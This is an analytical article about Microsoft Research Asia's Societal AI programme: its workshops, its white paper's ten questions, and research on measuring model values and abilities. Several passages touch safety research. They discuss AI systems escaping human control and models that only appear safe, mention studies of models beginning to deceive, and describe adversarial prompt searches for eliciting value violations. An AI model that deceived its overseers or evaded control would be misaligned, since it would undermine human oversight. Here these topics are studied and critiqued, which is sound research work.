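# Microsoft Research Asia's Societal AI programme and its white paper on research challenges

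## How the programme began and whom it works with

Societal AI is a research programme at Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), which has its headquarters in Beijing. Researchers in the programme study how AI affects society, and ask social scientists for help with problems that AI researchers usually treat as their own, such as testing what a model can do or making its behaviour accord with human values (value alignment). Much of the work concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The programme's early documents use the term "big models", which also covers image models. The programme's white paper, *Societal AI* (Shi, Li and Xie, 2025), sets out ten research questions for the field.

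Lidong Zhou, a specialist in distributed computer systems, has directed MSRA since 2021 and is also a corporate vice president of Microsoft, according to Microsoft Research. Xing Xie leads Societal AI from the lab's Social Computing Group. He was a senior principal research manager when the lab held its first workshop on the subject in 2022, and Microsoft Research now lists him as MSRA's assistant managing director. Beibei Shi, a principal research program manager and the white paper's first author, runs the collaborations with universities.

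The project page, Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* (2023), gives the mission as treating AI as "a technology that requires careful socio-technical integration" and not just as a technical tool. In plainer words, the people who build models should think about the society around them from the start, and should do so together with social scientists. The team names three priorities:

- evaluation, meaning new ways to measure what a model can do in tasks and settings that its makers did not foresee;
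- value alignment, with the stress on a broad range of human values and ethical principles;
- safety, reliability and controllability, as models come to act with more autonomy.

After these three priorities, the team is "also actively exploring" human-AI collaboration, interpretability (making a model's inner workings understandable), personalised AI and AI's impact on society. All three priorities are problems of building and testing models, with social science in a supporting role. The order is slightly odd for a programme with "societal" in its name, since an outsider might expect AI's effects on schools, jobs or government to come first.

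### From recommendation systems to the first workshop

In their Microsoft Research blog post, *Societal AI*, Shi, Haotian Li and Xie trace the programme's beginnings to nearly a decade before the white paper, when MSRA was working on personalised recommendation systems, which pick news, videos or products to suit each user. The researchers found a risk of echo chambers, in which users repeatedly meet similar viewpoints, and of polarisation, in which divisions between groups deepen. They then moved on to privacy, fairness and transparency, which Microsoft groups under the label "responsible AI".

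The agenda of the first workshop supports this history, though the programme's leaders wrote it afterwards and such histories tend to be tidier than the events. MSRA held the workshop online on 24 October 2022. One of its four sessions, "Responsibility in Personalization", opened with a talk on recommendation systems by Yongfeng Zhang of Rutgers University, who described their harms: users' distrust of recommendations they cannot understand or control, unfair algorithms, and the privacy risk of building a personal service on large amounts of private data.

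According to Microsoft Research's *Responsible AI Workshop* (2022), the organisers wanted sociologists to analyse how AI might stratify society and polarise opinion, and communication scientists to help with models that distribute information. They hoped psychologists could explain why people need transparent models and how best to show a model's inner mechanisms. They also wanted AI methods to be applied to problems in those fields. Nine of the fourteen listed speakers came from outside Microsoft, among them the legal scholar Rui Guo of Renmin University of China, the psychologist Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University and the sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago. All nine organisers came from MSRA.

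OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks after the workshop and one day after the second talk in MSRA's lecture series on responsible AI. Yet ChatGPT featured prominently when Xie discussed the white paper's origins with Gretchen Huizinga on *Abstracts*, a Microsoft Research podcast, when the paper came out. Xie said the idea for it "emerged in response to the shift" in AI, particularly since ChatGPT's release, and that MSRA felt a strong urgency to understand how these models were affecting education, the economy and people's understanding of themselves.

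Both accounts can be true if the white paper is considered separately from the collaboration behind it. In spring 2025, Xie also said that his team had worked with psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers for the past 30 months, which would put the start in autumn 2022, about when the workshop took place. Xie's keynote there already discussed the computing that large models require and how their complexity affects transparency and bias. So ChatGPT did not start the collaboration, but it probably widened its focus from the faults of particular systems to the effects of AI on society at large. The change of name fits this reading, since the 2022 events were titled "Responsible AI" and the project page for "Societal AI" dates from December 2023.

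### The later meetings

Three more online workshops followed in the first half of 2023, each on a different partner discipline. The February workshop, on law and ethics, discussed the ethical implications of big models. In its list of the programme's events, Microsoft Research gives as examples GPT, the scientific language model Galactica, and CLIP and DALL-E 2, which connect text with images. The April workshop, on psychology, dealt with the problem that models had become too complex for anyone to say easily how they relate to human cognition and behaviour, or what they imply for education.

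The third meeting, on sociology, took place on 16 May 2023 and is better documented than the earlier ones. Microsoft Research's *The Workshop on AI's impact on Society and Advancements in Technology* (2023) describes a closed-door event on social equality, class mobility and technological progress that also aimed to build a lasting network of scholars. It ran from eight in the evening until midnight in Beijing, which was morning on the American east coast, so that guests in the United States could take part. Yu Xie of Princeton University gave a keynote on AI and social inequality, and Evans gave one on science and skills. Panellists came from New York University, Carnegie Mellon University, the IT University of Copenhagen and Chinese universities. Junming Huang of Princeton chaired the workshop jointly with MSRA's researchers. Although the event was closed, MSRA posted slides and videos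 of both keynotes.

The next event on the list came more than a year later, on 5 July 2024, when MSRA hosted a day of talks at its headquarters for the Summer Institute in Computational Social Science, which trains researchers to study society with large data sets and computational methods. The same day, Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave a lecture in the Societal AI programme's series on whether LLMs can transform computational social science.

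The workshop in Beijing on 14 November 2024 had a more practical purpose. Microsoft Research's *2024 MSR Asia TAB Workshop* (2024) lists gathering critical feedback on the core questions and concepts of Societal AI among its goals, and the white paper appeared four months later. According to Microsoft Research's agenda, the speakers included legal scholars from Seoul National University, Macquarie University in Australia and Kyoto University, as well as Tianguang Meng, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The three talks in the session on social science were given by an MSRA researcher, an electronic engineer and a specialist in spatial information. Of the six people in the discussion that followed, only a master's student from Chicago had a social-science affiliation. The organisers had invited few social scientists who could challenge what AI researchers planned to do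 with their field.

The programme has continued to hold events since the white paper. An online event in May 2026 was about how an AI system should respond when honesty conflicts with kindness.

### Grants, visitors and lectures

Between meetings, most of the collaboration happens through university research projects that MSRA funds. Microsoft Research lists seven on the project page, five of which give a fair idea of the range.

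| Project | Investigators | University and field |
|---|---|---|
| The convergence of assessing human and big model capabilities | Fang Luo; Luning Sun | Beijing Normal University (psychology); University of Cambridge (psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits) |
| Measuring the occupational impact of LLM: Evidence from China | Tianguang Meng | Tsinghua University (political science) |
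| Enhancing compliance of LLMs with legal requirements through effective communication | Rui Guo; Haijun Jin | Renmin University of China (law) |
| A fair amount of stereotypical bias in pretrained language models | Yong Lim; Sangchul Park | Seoul National University (law) |
| Integrating human values into language models | JinYeong Bak | Sungkyunkwan University, South Korea (computing) |

The other two, by Masashi Sugiyama of the University of Tokyo and Steven Euijong Whang of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, are machine-learning projects on robustness, privacy and fairness.

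A second scheme, StarTrack, brings young academics to the lab for some months. The 2024 scholars included Xu Chen of Renmin University, who works on simulating societies with LLMs, and Linus Huang of the humanities division at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, whose project lets a model's values adapt to the user. In the AI and Society fellowships, scholars work on a problem that MSRA sets. Two legal scholars, Ryan Whalen of the University of Hong Kong and Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie, took on the challenge of protecting copyright in user data in the era of LLMs.

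Microsoft Research published an article about the visits of its two StarTrack scholars of 2025. Yupeng Li of Hong Kong Baptist University arrived in May and stayed for nearly six months. He and his hosts agreed to start a new project rather than extend an existing one. They settled on what would make LLMs trustworthy, including whether a model's values shift or it begins to deceive once it has human-like attributes. Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University, who has a background in psychology, came for three months to apply psychometrics to the testing of AI. His team began to collect models' answers to individual test questions, because most evaluation studies report only final scores. The article advertises the 2026 round, so its praise of the lab is not impartial. Xiao's remark that a project of this size might not have been chosen with only a university's resources is more informative.

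Giving a guest lecture is the least demanding way to take part in the programme. MSRA held sixteen lectures between November 2022 and July 2025, and the mix of speakers changed as the programme did. Three of the first four lectures were about making machine learning fair or robust. The next four were given by speakers from political science, law and sociology.

Researchers often seem to get grants after giving a talk. The project page names sixteen outside researchers (project leaders, 2024 StarTrack scholars and fellows), and at least ten of them have spoken at a workshop or in the lecture series. Whang used his lecture to propose joint work with MSRA, and Sugiyama's project has the same title as his lecture. But the list of projects has no dates, so some of the grants may have come before the talks.

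Those sixteen names also show which fields are poorly represented in the programme. Six are legal scholars, six work in computing or AI, two in psychology or psychometrics, one in political science and one in the humanities. None is a sociologist, although sociologists gave four of the sixteen lectures and both keynotes in May 2023. Philosophy is hardly represented either, which is surprising given how often Xie mentions philosophers as partners.

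Six of the sixteen work in mainland China, four in South Korea, two in Hong Kong, and one each in Japan, Australia, Britain and Spain. American universities supply many of the speakers but had none of these sixteen places, though Xiao's visit in 2025 is an exception. South Asia, Africa and Latin America are not represented. Jacki O'Neill spoke in November 2024 about how poorly generative AI serves Africa, but she directs Microsoft's own laboratory in Nairobi. This absence matters little for work on robustness but more for value alignment, because the programme has promised to reflect a broad spectrum of human values and needs people to identify them.

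### Different languages and a different pace

Huizinga asked Xie how hard it had been to put philosophical questions into a form that scientists can act on. He answered that it was "actually not easy", because social scientists and AI researchers usually "speak different languages" and their research moves at a very different pace. His team therefore first had to find out how the two sides could talk to each other. The remedies he and Huizinga discussed were workshops, joint projects, visits to the lab and interns whom MSRA supervises together with its partners. On human values, his team studied the latest work in the partner disciplines and then tried to adapt it to AI.

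He gave no example of a project that went wrong for these reasons, but the November 2024 agenda illustrates the difference in pace. Jitao Sang, who works on AI at Beijing Jiaotong University, presented first thoughts on alignment after o1, an OpenAI model that was then two months old. Twenty minutes later, two law professors from Seoul presented a human-rights framework for new technologies that they had been refining for three years. Both speeds are reasonable in their own fields, but several generations of models will come out while a legal scholar spends three years on a framework, and an AI researcher who wants advice on the current model cannot wait that long.

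Near the end of the interview, Xie listed three open problems: how to build a truly interdisciplinary field, how to reconcile the two sides' timelines, methods and cultures, and how to train people who are fluent in both. Joint internships are the closest the programme has come to solving the training problem. Li recommended one of his doctoral students to the lab as an intern, and the student stayed on after Li returned to Hong Kong.

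## What the white paper asks and how it was received

Microsoft published the white paper in March 2025 as technical report MSR-TR-2025-12. Microsoft Research credits Shi, Li, Xie and the "Societal AI Team". The blog post and the *Abstracts* podcast followed two months later, on 5 May 2025. Companies issue technical reports themselves, without a journal's peer review, though the blog post thanks unnamed "reviewers".

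The white paper is a research agenda and has no single method or central experiment. In a discussion with Xie, Huizinga called it "more of a thought leadership piece". Xie gave three purposes for it: to document what his team had learned, to guide future research and to start a conversation with collaborators in other disciplines. Because of that third purpose, the paper's reception matters more than it would for a report of results.

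### Why Xie calls collaboration essential

Xie's key takeaway was that AI is "becoming a social actor". He argued that researchers must therefore study it as a changing system that affects human values, cognition, culture and governance, and that this makes work across disciplines "no longer optional". Social scientists have tools for understanding complexity, bias and trust, which could save AI researchers from having to repair damage later. Before the paper came out, Microsoft Research had already described AI in its text for the November 2024 workshop as more than a tool and as "evolving into a companion to humans".

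"Social actor" could mean only that the output of AI systems changes what people believe and do, which was already true of the recommendation systems that MSRA studied a decade ago. It could also mean something stronger, that an AI system has a place in society somewhat like that of a person or an institution, perhaps with responsibilities of its own. Xie did not say which he meant, but his argument depends only on the weaker meaning.

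It also needs the premise that AI researchers cannot get the necessary knowledge by themselves, for example by reading psychology journals. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, provide some evidence on this. They collected 101,919 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find sentences expressing ethical values or social concerns in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

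The averages support Xie's view. In papers by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists, 20.9% of the sentences expressed such concerns, compared with 7.8% for teams of only computer scientists. The main research question was about a social issue in 35% of the first group's papers and 8% of the second's. The trend over time supports his view less. Teams of only computer scientists produced 49.0% of all sentences expressing these concerns in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024, although their share of the teams did not change significantly. Over the same years, the share of these sentences from teams with social scientists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

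So AI researchers can evidently take up social questions without partners. The classifier does not measure how well they answer them, since it counts a passing promise of fairness the same as a sentence from a careful study of fairness. Markus and colleagues also point out that some of the "computer scientists" may be computational social scientists, misclassified because of their publication records. Collaboration may still be essential for getting the answers right. Xie's case would be stronger with an example of a social scientist catching a mistake that AI researchers had made alone, but all his examples in the interview were of ideas and methods that his team had borrowed. The white paper has no named author from outside Microsoft.

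### Harmony, synergy and resilience

The agenda has three guiding principles, and in the blog post Microsoft Research gives each of them one sentence.

Harmony means that AI should minimise conflict and build trust so that people accept it. A harmonious system would presumably behave in ways acceptable to people with different values. But people may trust and accept a pleasant chatbot that is often wrong, so a better aim would be for their trust to match the system's reliability. Some conflict is also useful. Workers who object to the software that sets their shifts may have a good case, and a designer who treats their objection only as conflict to be minimised will miss it.

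Synergy means that AI should complement human abilities, so that the two together achieve what neither could alone. This principle is the easiest to test, and it requires more than AI improving a person's performance. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly, an AI system reads 90% correctly, and the doctor using the system reads 87% correctly. The system has helped the doctor, but there is no synergy because the pair does worse than the system alone.

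Resilience means that AI should be robust and adaptable as society and technology change. An AI legal assistant, for instance, should cope with oddly phrased questions and change its answers when the law changes. Robustness and adaptability can conflict, because a system that adapts easily may also change when it shouldn't. The blog post doesn't say which principle should take priority when two conflict.

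### The ten questions

Xie said the questions run in two directions: how AI affects society, and how social science can help solve technical problems such as alignment and safety. He did not assign each question to a direction, so the table's last column is an interpretation.

| Subject | What the white paper asks | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Values | How can AI be aligned with the diverse values and ethical principles that people hold? | Social science helps AI |
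| Safety | How can developers ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable as it becomes more autonomous? | Social science helps AI |
| Evaluation | How can researchers test what AI can do in tasks and settings that nobody foresaw? | Social science helps AI |
| Interpretability | How can people get a clearer view of how AI reaches its decisions? | Social science helps AI |
| Human thought | How will AI change the way people think, learn and create, and what new abilities might follow? | AI affects society |
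| Work | How will AI change work, collaboration and business models around the world? | AI affects society |
| Social science | How will AI change the methods of social science, and what might researchers learn with it? | AI affects society, loosely |
| Fairness | How can designers make AI fair and inclusive across cultures, regions and demographic groups? | Both |
| Human-AI collaboration | How can people and AI work together so as to enhance human abilities? | Both |
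| Regulation | How should regulation evolve to govern AI responsibly and encourage countries to cooperate? | Neither |

Fairness belongs in both directions because unfair treatment is a social harm and also a fault that engineers have to measure and remove. Human-AI collaboration also belongs in both, since it involves the design of a system and the behaviour of its users. The question about social science fits awkwardly. It concerns an effect of AI on one part of society, but it mostly describes AI researchers helping social scientists, which is the reverse of Xie's second direction. Regulation fits neither direction because it involves society acting on AI. The blog post lists governance among the fields that AI affects, but how AI changes government is a different question from how governments should regulate AI.

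According to Xie, the questions came out of "extensive dialogue" with social scientists and with computer scientists working on the technical side of AI. Much of that dialogue took place at the workshops. In the interview he did not name any question the team had considered and dropped, or give a rule for choosing. The wording also varies. The diagram in the blog post has "AI's impact on scientific discoveries" where the question in the list is only about the methods of social science, and the two would need quite different studies. On the white paper's page, Microsoft Research promises "ongoing refinement" of the questions, so the authors may well regard them as provisional.

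### Could anyone answer them?

Almost none of the ten questions could be answered as written. Six begin with "How can" and call for a design or a method, one is about how regulation should change, and three begin with "How will" and call for a forecast. The forecasting questions are the vaguest. The one about work specifies no date, country or measure, so no finding could settle it, though almost any finding about jobs would count as a contribution. The question in Meng's project on the occupational impact of LLMs in China is much easier to answer because it specifies the technology, the country and the outcome.

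The question about evaluation is the most specific of the ten. Researchers can treat it as a prediction problem, using a model's results on known tasks to predict how it will do on new ones and then checking the predictions. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València has such a project with MSRA, which Microsoft Research lists as "Evaluation of Foundation Models as a Predictive Problem". (Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses.) The question about interpretability is vaguer because it doesn't specify who needs to understand the system, and an engineer looking for a fault needs a different explanation from a judge hearing a complaint.

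The agenda's broad questions are useful because they let both sociologists and engineers contribute to the programme, and Xie called the paper "a starting point". But the blog post also calls the agenda "actionable" and a roadmap for researchers, policymakers and industry leaders. A roadmap should give some idea of what to do first, and the ten questions have no obvious ranking. The blog post's list opens with values, while its diagram starts with safety and reliability. The programme's three stated priorities (evaluation, value alignment and safety) are the nearest thing to an order of importance. Fairness and regulation are not among those priorities or the further directions the team says it is exploring, although MSRA funds projects on both.

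*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, is narrower than MSRA's white paper. It makes fifteen proposals, seven on governance, five on understanding AI systems and three on improving AI's social effects. Its fourteen authors come from universities and independent research organisations. Like MSRA's team, they started from conversations between groups that usually work apart, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They say they left out proposals that involved no new research, won little support from participants, or had no contributor available to discuss them in depth.

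Curtis and colleagues treat values in more detail than the white paper, which asks how to align AI with diverse values. They want methods for combining many people's preferences, and they separate three questions that such methods cannot settle: who has a say, how to measure what people prefer, and how to combine the results. A research team could start on any of these. Even narrower proposals include evaluating reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score another model's answers while that model is being trained, and working out what support whistleblowers at AI companies need.

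The whistleblower proposal concerns the power of the companies, which none of the white paper's ten questions addresses directly. It would be a delicate subject for a Microsoft laboratory. None of the other agenda's fifteen proposals is devoted to jobs, education or the methods of social science. That agenda covers less of society than the white paper but gives researchers a better idea of what to do next.

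### Severe risks from autonomous systems

The safety question is the only one of the ten that bears directly on severe risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control. It refers to controllability and growing autonomy. But when Huizinga and Xie discussed it in the podcast and she asked what framework the team had used, he talked about alignment and evaluation. He said developers need a way to embed values "truly and deeply" in a model, and then a way to check that a model that looks safe "is actually doing the right thing". He mentioned work with psychometricians on more scientific tests for this.

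The worry about models that only look safe is serious, and testing their behaviour is a reasonable response. But the answer includes no plan for when alignment fails and the tests miss the failure. He did not mention limits on what a system may do, monitoring while it works or a reliable way to stop it, all of which would belong under "controllable". A short podcast is not the place for a full safety plan, so the omissions may reflect the team's interests more than what it would accept as sufficient.

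Curtis and colleagues are more explicit. They list the loss of human control over society's decisions among the risks that AI safety researchers study, along with systems that relentlessly pursue undesirable targets. They come closest to addressing the loss of control when they propose designing systems that put safety, transparency and human review first.

Another part of Microsoft has since given human control of AI much more attention. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that Microsoft AI had released a 37-page draft code to guide its development of models in 2027 and beyond. The draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A code for a company's own models serves a different purpose from a research agenda, and this one came out eighteen months after the white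 paper, when the question was more pressing. Still, the code's main subject is human control, whereas the white paper covers safety, reliability and control in a single question.

### Reception

The white paper's page carries two endorsements, neither of them independent. One is by Zhou, MSRA's director. The other is by the sociologist James Evans, who calls the paper "a critical first step" and "a solid foundation for future work". The page lists his posts at the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute but not his ties to the programme. In its blog post, which carries a differently worded endorsement, Microsoft Research calls him a "research collaborator". He had also spoken at two of the programme's workshops.

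He is therefore not an outside reviewer, though his praise may still be sincere, and his work with the team puts him in a good position to judge whether it listens to sociologists. His most useful remark is that it will be essential to develop "robust oversight systems", which is close to what was missing from Xie's answer on safety.

Scholarly citations are harder to judge. Microsoft Research's publication record lists zero citations, but the date of the count is blank, so the zero is probably a default value. Markus and colleagues use the phrase "societal AI" in the title of their study, but they apply it to a whole field of research and do not review Microsoft's agenda, so the phrase is not a sign of influence.

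The paper has received very little independent criticism, and no outside scholar seems to have published a detailed review by December 2026. That is a poor result for a paper meant to open a conversation between disciplines. Its breadth is probably part of the reason. Few people would deny that AI should be fair, safe and consistent with human values, and a list of questions gives a critic little to refute. Xie also hoped that policymakers and industry leaders would benefit from the paper's practical questions about governance, but there is little sign in the press or in policy documents that they have used it.

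## Whether human values can be defined and measured in AI models

Anyone who tries to align AI with human values must first decide what a value is. Xie told Huizinga in the podcast that philosophers and sociologists have studied values for hundreds of years, and that AI researchers "can borrow those expertise". In the Value Compass project, his team takes a theory of values from social science, scores what a model writes against that theory, and proposes to train the model towards a chosen profile of values.

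### Ten values from psychology

In 2023, many developers described their goal as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, or listed specific risks to avoid, such as insults and breaches of privacy. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) objected that the first goal is unclear and that a list covers only the risks somebody has already thought of. They turned to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which holds that people in all cultures recognise the same ten values but differ in how much importance they give to each.

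| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and choice); stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by society's standards); power (status and control over people or resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms); tradition (respect for custom and religion) |
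| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself); universalism (the welfare of everyone) |

The tenth value, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), falls between the first two groups. Openness to change tends to conflict with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence.

### From an answer to a profile

The method in *Value FULCRA* has five steps:

1. Collect answers from models. The team took 5,000 answers to 2,500 questions, most of which people had written to provoke harmful replies.
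2. Label each answer +1 if it supports a value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it has no clear connection. GPT-4 did this with five differently worded prompts and the majority decided. Three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the cases where the five disagreed most.
3. Train a smaller model on these labels, so that it can score new answers.
4. Choose a target profile. It can come from a group such as sociologists, from a national survey, or from a questionnaire that the user fills in.
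5. Train the model to reduce the distance between its answers and the target.

One of the team's examples is a question about how much a hitman costs. An answer that warned about the law and offered help scored +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer that listed prices scored +1 for achievement, because it completed the task, and −1 for conformity and security.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the target is used. A user asks whether to leave a steady job and start a company. Answer A urges the user to resign at once, and answer B suggests starting the company at weekends. The table omits six values, which are zero throughout.

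| | Self-direction | Achievement | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Answer B | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Cautious target | +0.5 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Ambitious target | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each value. Answer A is 2.3 from the cautious target and answer B is 0.7, so training would favour B. With the ambitious target, the distances are 0.5 and 1.8, so training would favour A. The method's main attraction is that the same scores can serve people who want different things from a model.

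However, Schwartz's surveys measure how important a value is to someone compared with other values, whereas the labels record whether an answer supports or opposes it. A person who ranks power last doesn't necessarily want advice that opposes power. Researchers therefore have to convert importance into support before they can use a national survey as a target, and Yao and colleagues say only that the target can be derived statistically.

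The scoring is also weakest for security and benevolence, two values that came up often in these answers. The best trained scorer matched the labels 83% of the time overall, 96% for tradition, 72% for security and 63% for benevolence. The high figures are mostly for values that came up rarely, where a scorer can do well by nearly always choosing "no connection". The 2023 version of the paper describes the fifth step, training towards the target, but does not test it.

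### What the team's tests found

A model might pick the kind answer in a questionnaire and still write something cruel. *DENEVIL* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested what models write, using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. ChatGPT wrote short stories in which somebody breaks one of 522 principles, such as not discriminating by nationality, and the opening of each story became a test prompt. An algorithm then improved each prompt by repeatedly generating continuations that broke the principle and rewriting the prompt to make such continuations more likely. Each prompt concerns a single principle, so the tests don't cover conflicts between values.

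Duan and colleagues gave the 2,397 prompts to 27 models and used a classifier to judge ten continuations of each prompt. ChatGPT did best, but its average violation rate was about 70%. The rate fell to 57.6% when a second model added an instruction suited to each prompt, and to 58.3% when ChatGPT instead criticised and revised its own text.

Developers replaced these models long ago, so the results are out of date. Even in 2023, the 70% did not show how the models behaved in ordinary use, because the algorithm had searched for prompts that cause failures. It is also doubtful that a model's continuation of a story reveals its values, since a novelist can write a convincing thief without being one. GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT on this test, and one of the team's guesses is that GPT-4 wrote more elaborate stories, with more room for bad behaviour. If so, the test partly measured storytelling.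 Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader platform, which scored 33 models on 27 dimensions: Schwartz's ten values, the five moral foundations, six traits that an earlier study derived from language models, and six kinds of safety risk. James Evans, who endorsed the white paper, is a co-author. A generator writes new questions as models improve, so that the questions can't have been in their training data. It favours questions that require a value judgement and that models answer differently. Users can choose how much weight each dimension gets, or compare a model's Schwartz profile with survey results for countries such as Britain, China and the United States. The platform covers only a small number of cultures, because good survey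 data are scarce for the rest.

o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 scored nearly the same on a fixed set of questions, but their scores diverged on the generated questions. On one question that compared learning by experience with traditional teaching, o3-mini favoured experience, consistent with the priority it gives to self-direction and stimulation. DeepSeek-R1 favoured standardised teaching, consistent with the priority it gives to conformity.

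Yao and colleagues treat the similar scores on the fixed questions as a fault in those questions, and find it implausible that a Chinese model should resemble an American one. But models that learn from much the same text may have similar values. A generator that looks for disagreement will find some, and the differences may be real without being typical of how the models behave. The team's user study can't settle this either. Its fifteen participants, eleven of them AI researchers, found the platform informative and easy to use, but they had no way to check whether the scores were true.

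### When the wording changes

The team had a good reason to prefer free text to questionnaires. Other researchers had given Schwartz's surveys to language models, and in 2023 Yao and colleagues called the results unreliable because models are sensitive to prompt wording. If a reworded survey gives the same model a different profile, it's hard to say which profile is the model's own. The same sensitivity appears outside surveys. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites several studies in which small changes in a user's input altered what a model wrote. People's answers shift with wording too, but psychologists can compare a person's answers with what that person does elsewhere.

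Free-text answers don't remove the problem, since every test question is still a prompt and another model scores the answers. When GPT-4 labelled answers twice with the same prompt, its labels agreed more than 80% of the time. With differently worded prompts, consistency on the ten values was around 0.72. The team found that human annotators were no more consistent.

Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a finance study, compared how seven models from seven developers scored 1,946 company earnings calls on thirteen measures. The measure of how specific the language is follows a fixed rule, yet the two most advanced models' scores on it correlated at only 0.61. Whether an answer expresses benevolence is surely harder to judge. A single value score is therefore of little use without the spread across rewordings and across several scoring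 models.

### Evaluation as prediction

Abilities are easier to test than values in one respect, because most questions that test them have a right answer. But in the abstract of his lecture for Microsoft Research, José Hernández-Orallo wrote that the usual method, evaluation by aggregate scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), is "not fit for purpose" now that models are so general. A score of 80% on a mathematics test, for example, doesn't show which problems the model will fail. He prefers to treat evaluation as prediction, which requires describing what a task demands and what a model can do in the same terms. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), he, Wang, Jiang, Xie and colleagues had already argued that psychometrics is a better basis for evaluation than task benchmarks.

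The two also worked with Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which puts the idea into practice. It defines 18 scales for what a task demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect).

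The team ran 15 models on these questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it succeeds more often on questions below that level. Unlike an average score, this figure shouldn't fall merely because harder questions are added to the test.

For each model, the team also trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They measured the program's performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones (0.79), and its score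 fell much further on new benchmarks. The scales therefore help most with unfamiliar material, where people need a forecast. However, the ratings-based program's drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which are now the standard type.

*Nature* has since published the paper. *ADeLe*, a Microsoft Research blog post of April 2026, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. The blog post may have confused accuracy with AUROC, which is not the percentage of correct forecasts. In the 2025 version of the paper, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. GPT-4o also answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

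Bernard Koch, another of the programme's invited speakers, complains instead that benchmarks narrow a field. Researchers tend to work on whatever gets scored. The ratings by Zhou and colleagues give his complaint some support. Most of the 20 benchmarks they drew on require no understanding of other people's minds, and they had only about 300 questions to measure that ability. General scales reveal such gaps, but if everyone adopted the same eighteen scales, those could also narrow the field. The field may currently be too divided for that to happen. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes schools of evaluation that often develop in isolation and use conflicting terms.

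Researchers could hold value scores to the same standard of prediction. If a model scores high on security, the score should predict what the model does in situations unlike the test, and researchers could count how often the prediction is right. Zhou and colleagues say that others could extend their method to propensities, meaning tendencies that affect safety or fairness. *Value Compass Benchmarks* offers one worked case, about teaching methods, as its evidence that scores correspond to behaviour, far fewer than the thousands of predictions that support the ability scales.

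### Who decides and who checks

Even good forecasts would not settle which values a model ought to have. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argued at the programme's first workshop that engineers should not decide this. In her abstract for Microsoft Research, she gave them only a part in defining values. Cultures differ over ethics, people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it, and some values are already law. She would therefore keep the definitions in a module outside the model and supply them with the input. A community could then revise its rules without retraining the model.

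The team's framework partly accommodates Fung's view. Its target profile is separate from the model, and people other than engineers can set it. The instructions that Duan and colleagues added to ChatGPT's prompts also come from outside the model, and their classifier follows a method from Fung's research group. But engineers chose Schwartz's theory and GPT-4 did most of the labelling, so engineers had made many of the decisions before any sociologist or user could pick a target. Training towards the target also puts the values back inside the model.

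Under Fung's proposal, a model would still rely on judgement formed in training to interpret a rule such as "respect your elders". Somebody must also decide what the model does when no rule fits, or when a user supplies a cruel one. External rules are easier to inspect and replace, but they can't supply all of a model's values.

Jonathan Zhu, a computational social scientist at City University of Hong Kong, told the same workshop that people rarely ask how responsible AI products are once they are in use, and that those who do ask often settle for anecdotes. Taking evidence-based medicine as his model, he wanted evidence that came from proven methods and was "completely independent" of the process, data and staff behind the product.

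By that standard the value tests do only moderately well. MSRA's researchers didn't build o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1, but Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, whose models are among the 33 tested. OpenAI's models also helped to make the tests. GPT-4 labelled the data for a scorer that ranked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 above their rivals on safety-related values, and ChatGPT did best on a test that used stories it had written. The team partly answers both points. An open-source scoring model also ranked the two GPT models first, and ChatGPT still did best on prompts written by other models.

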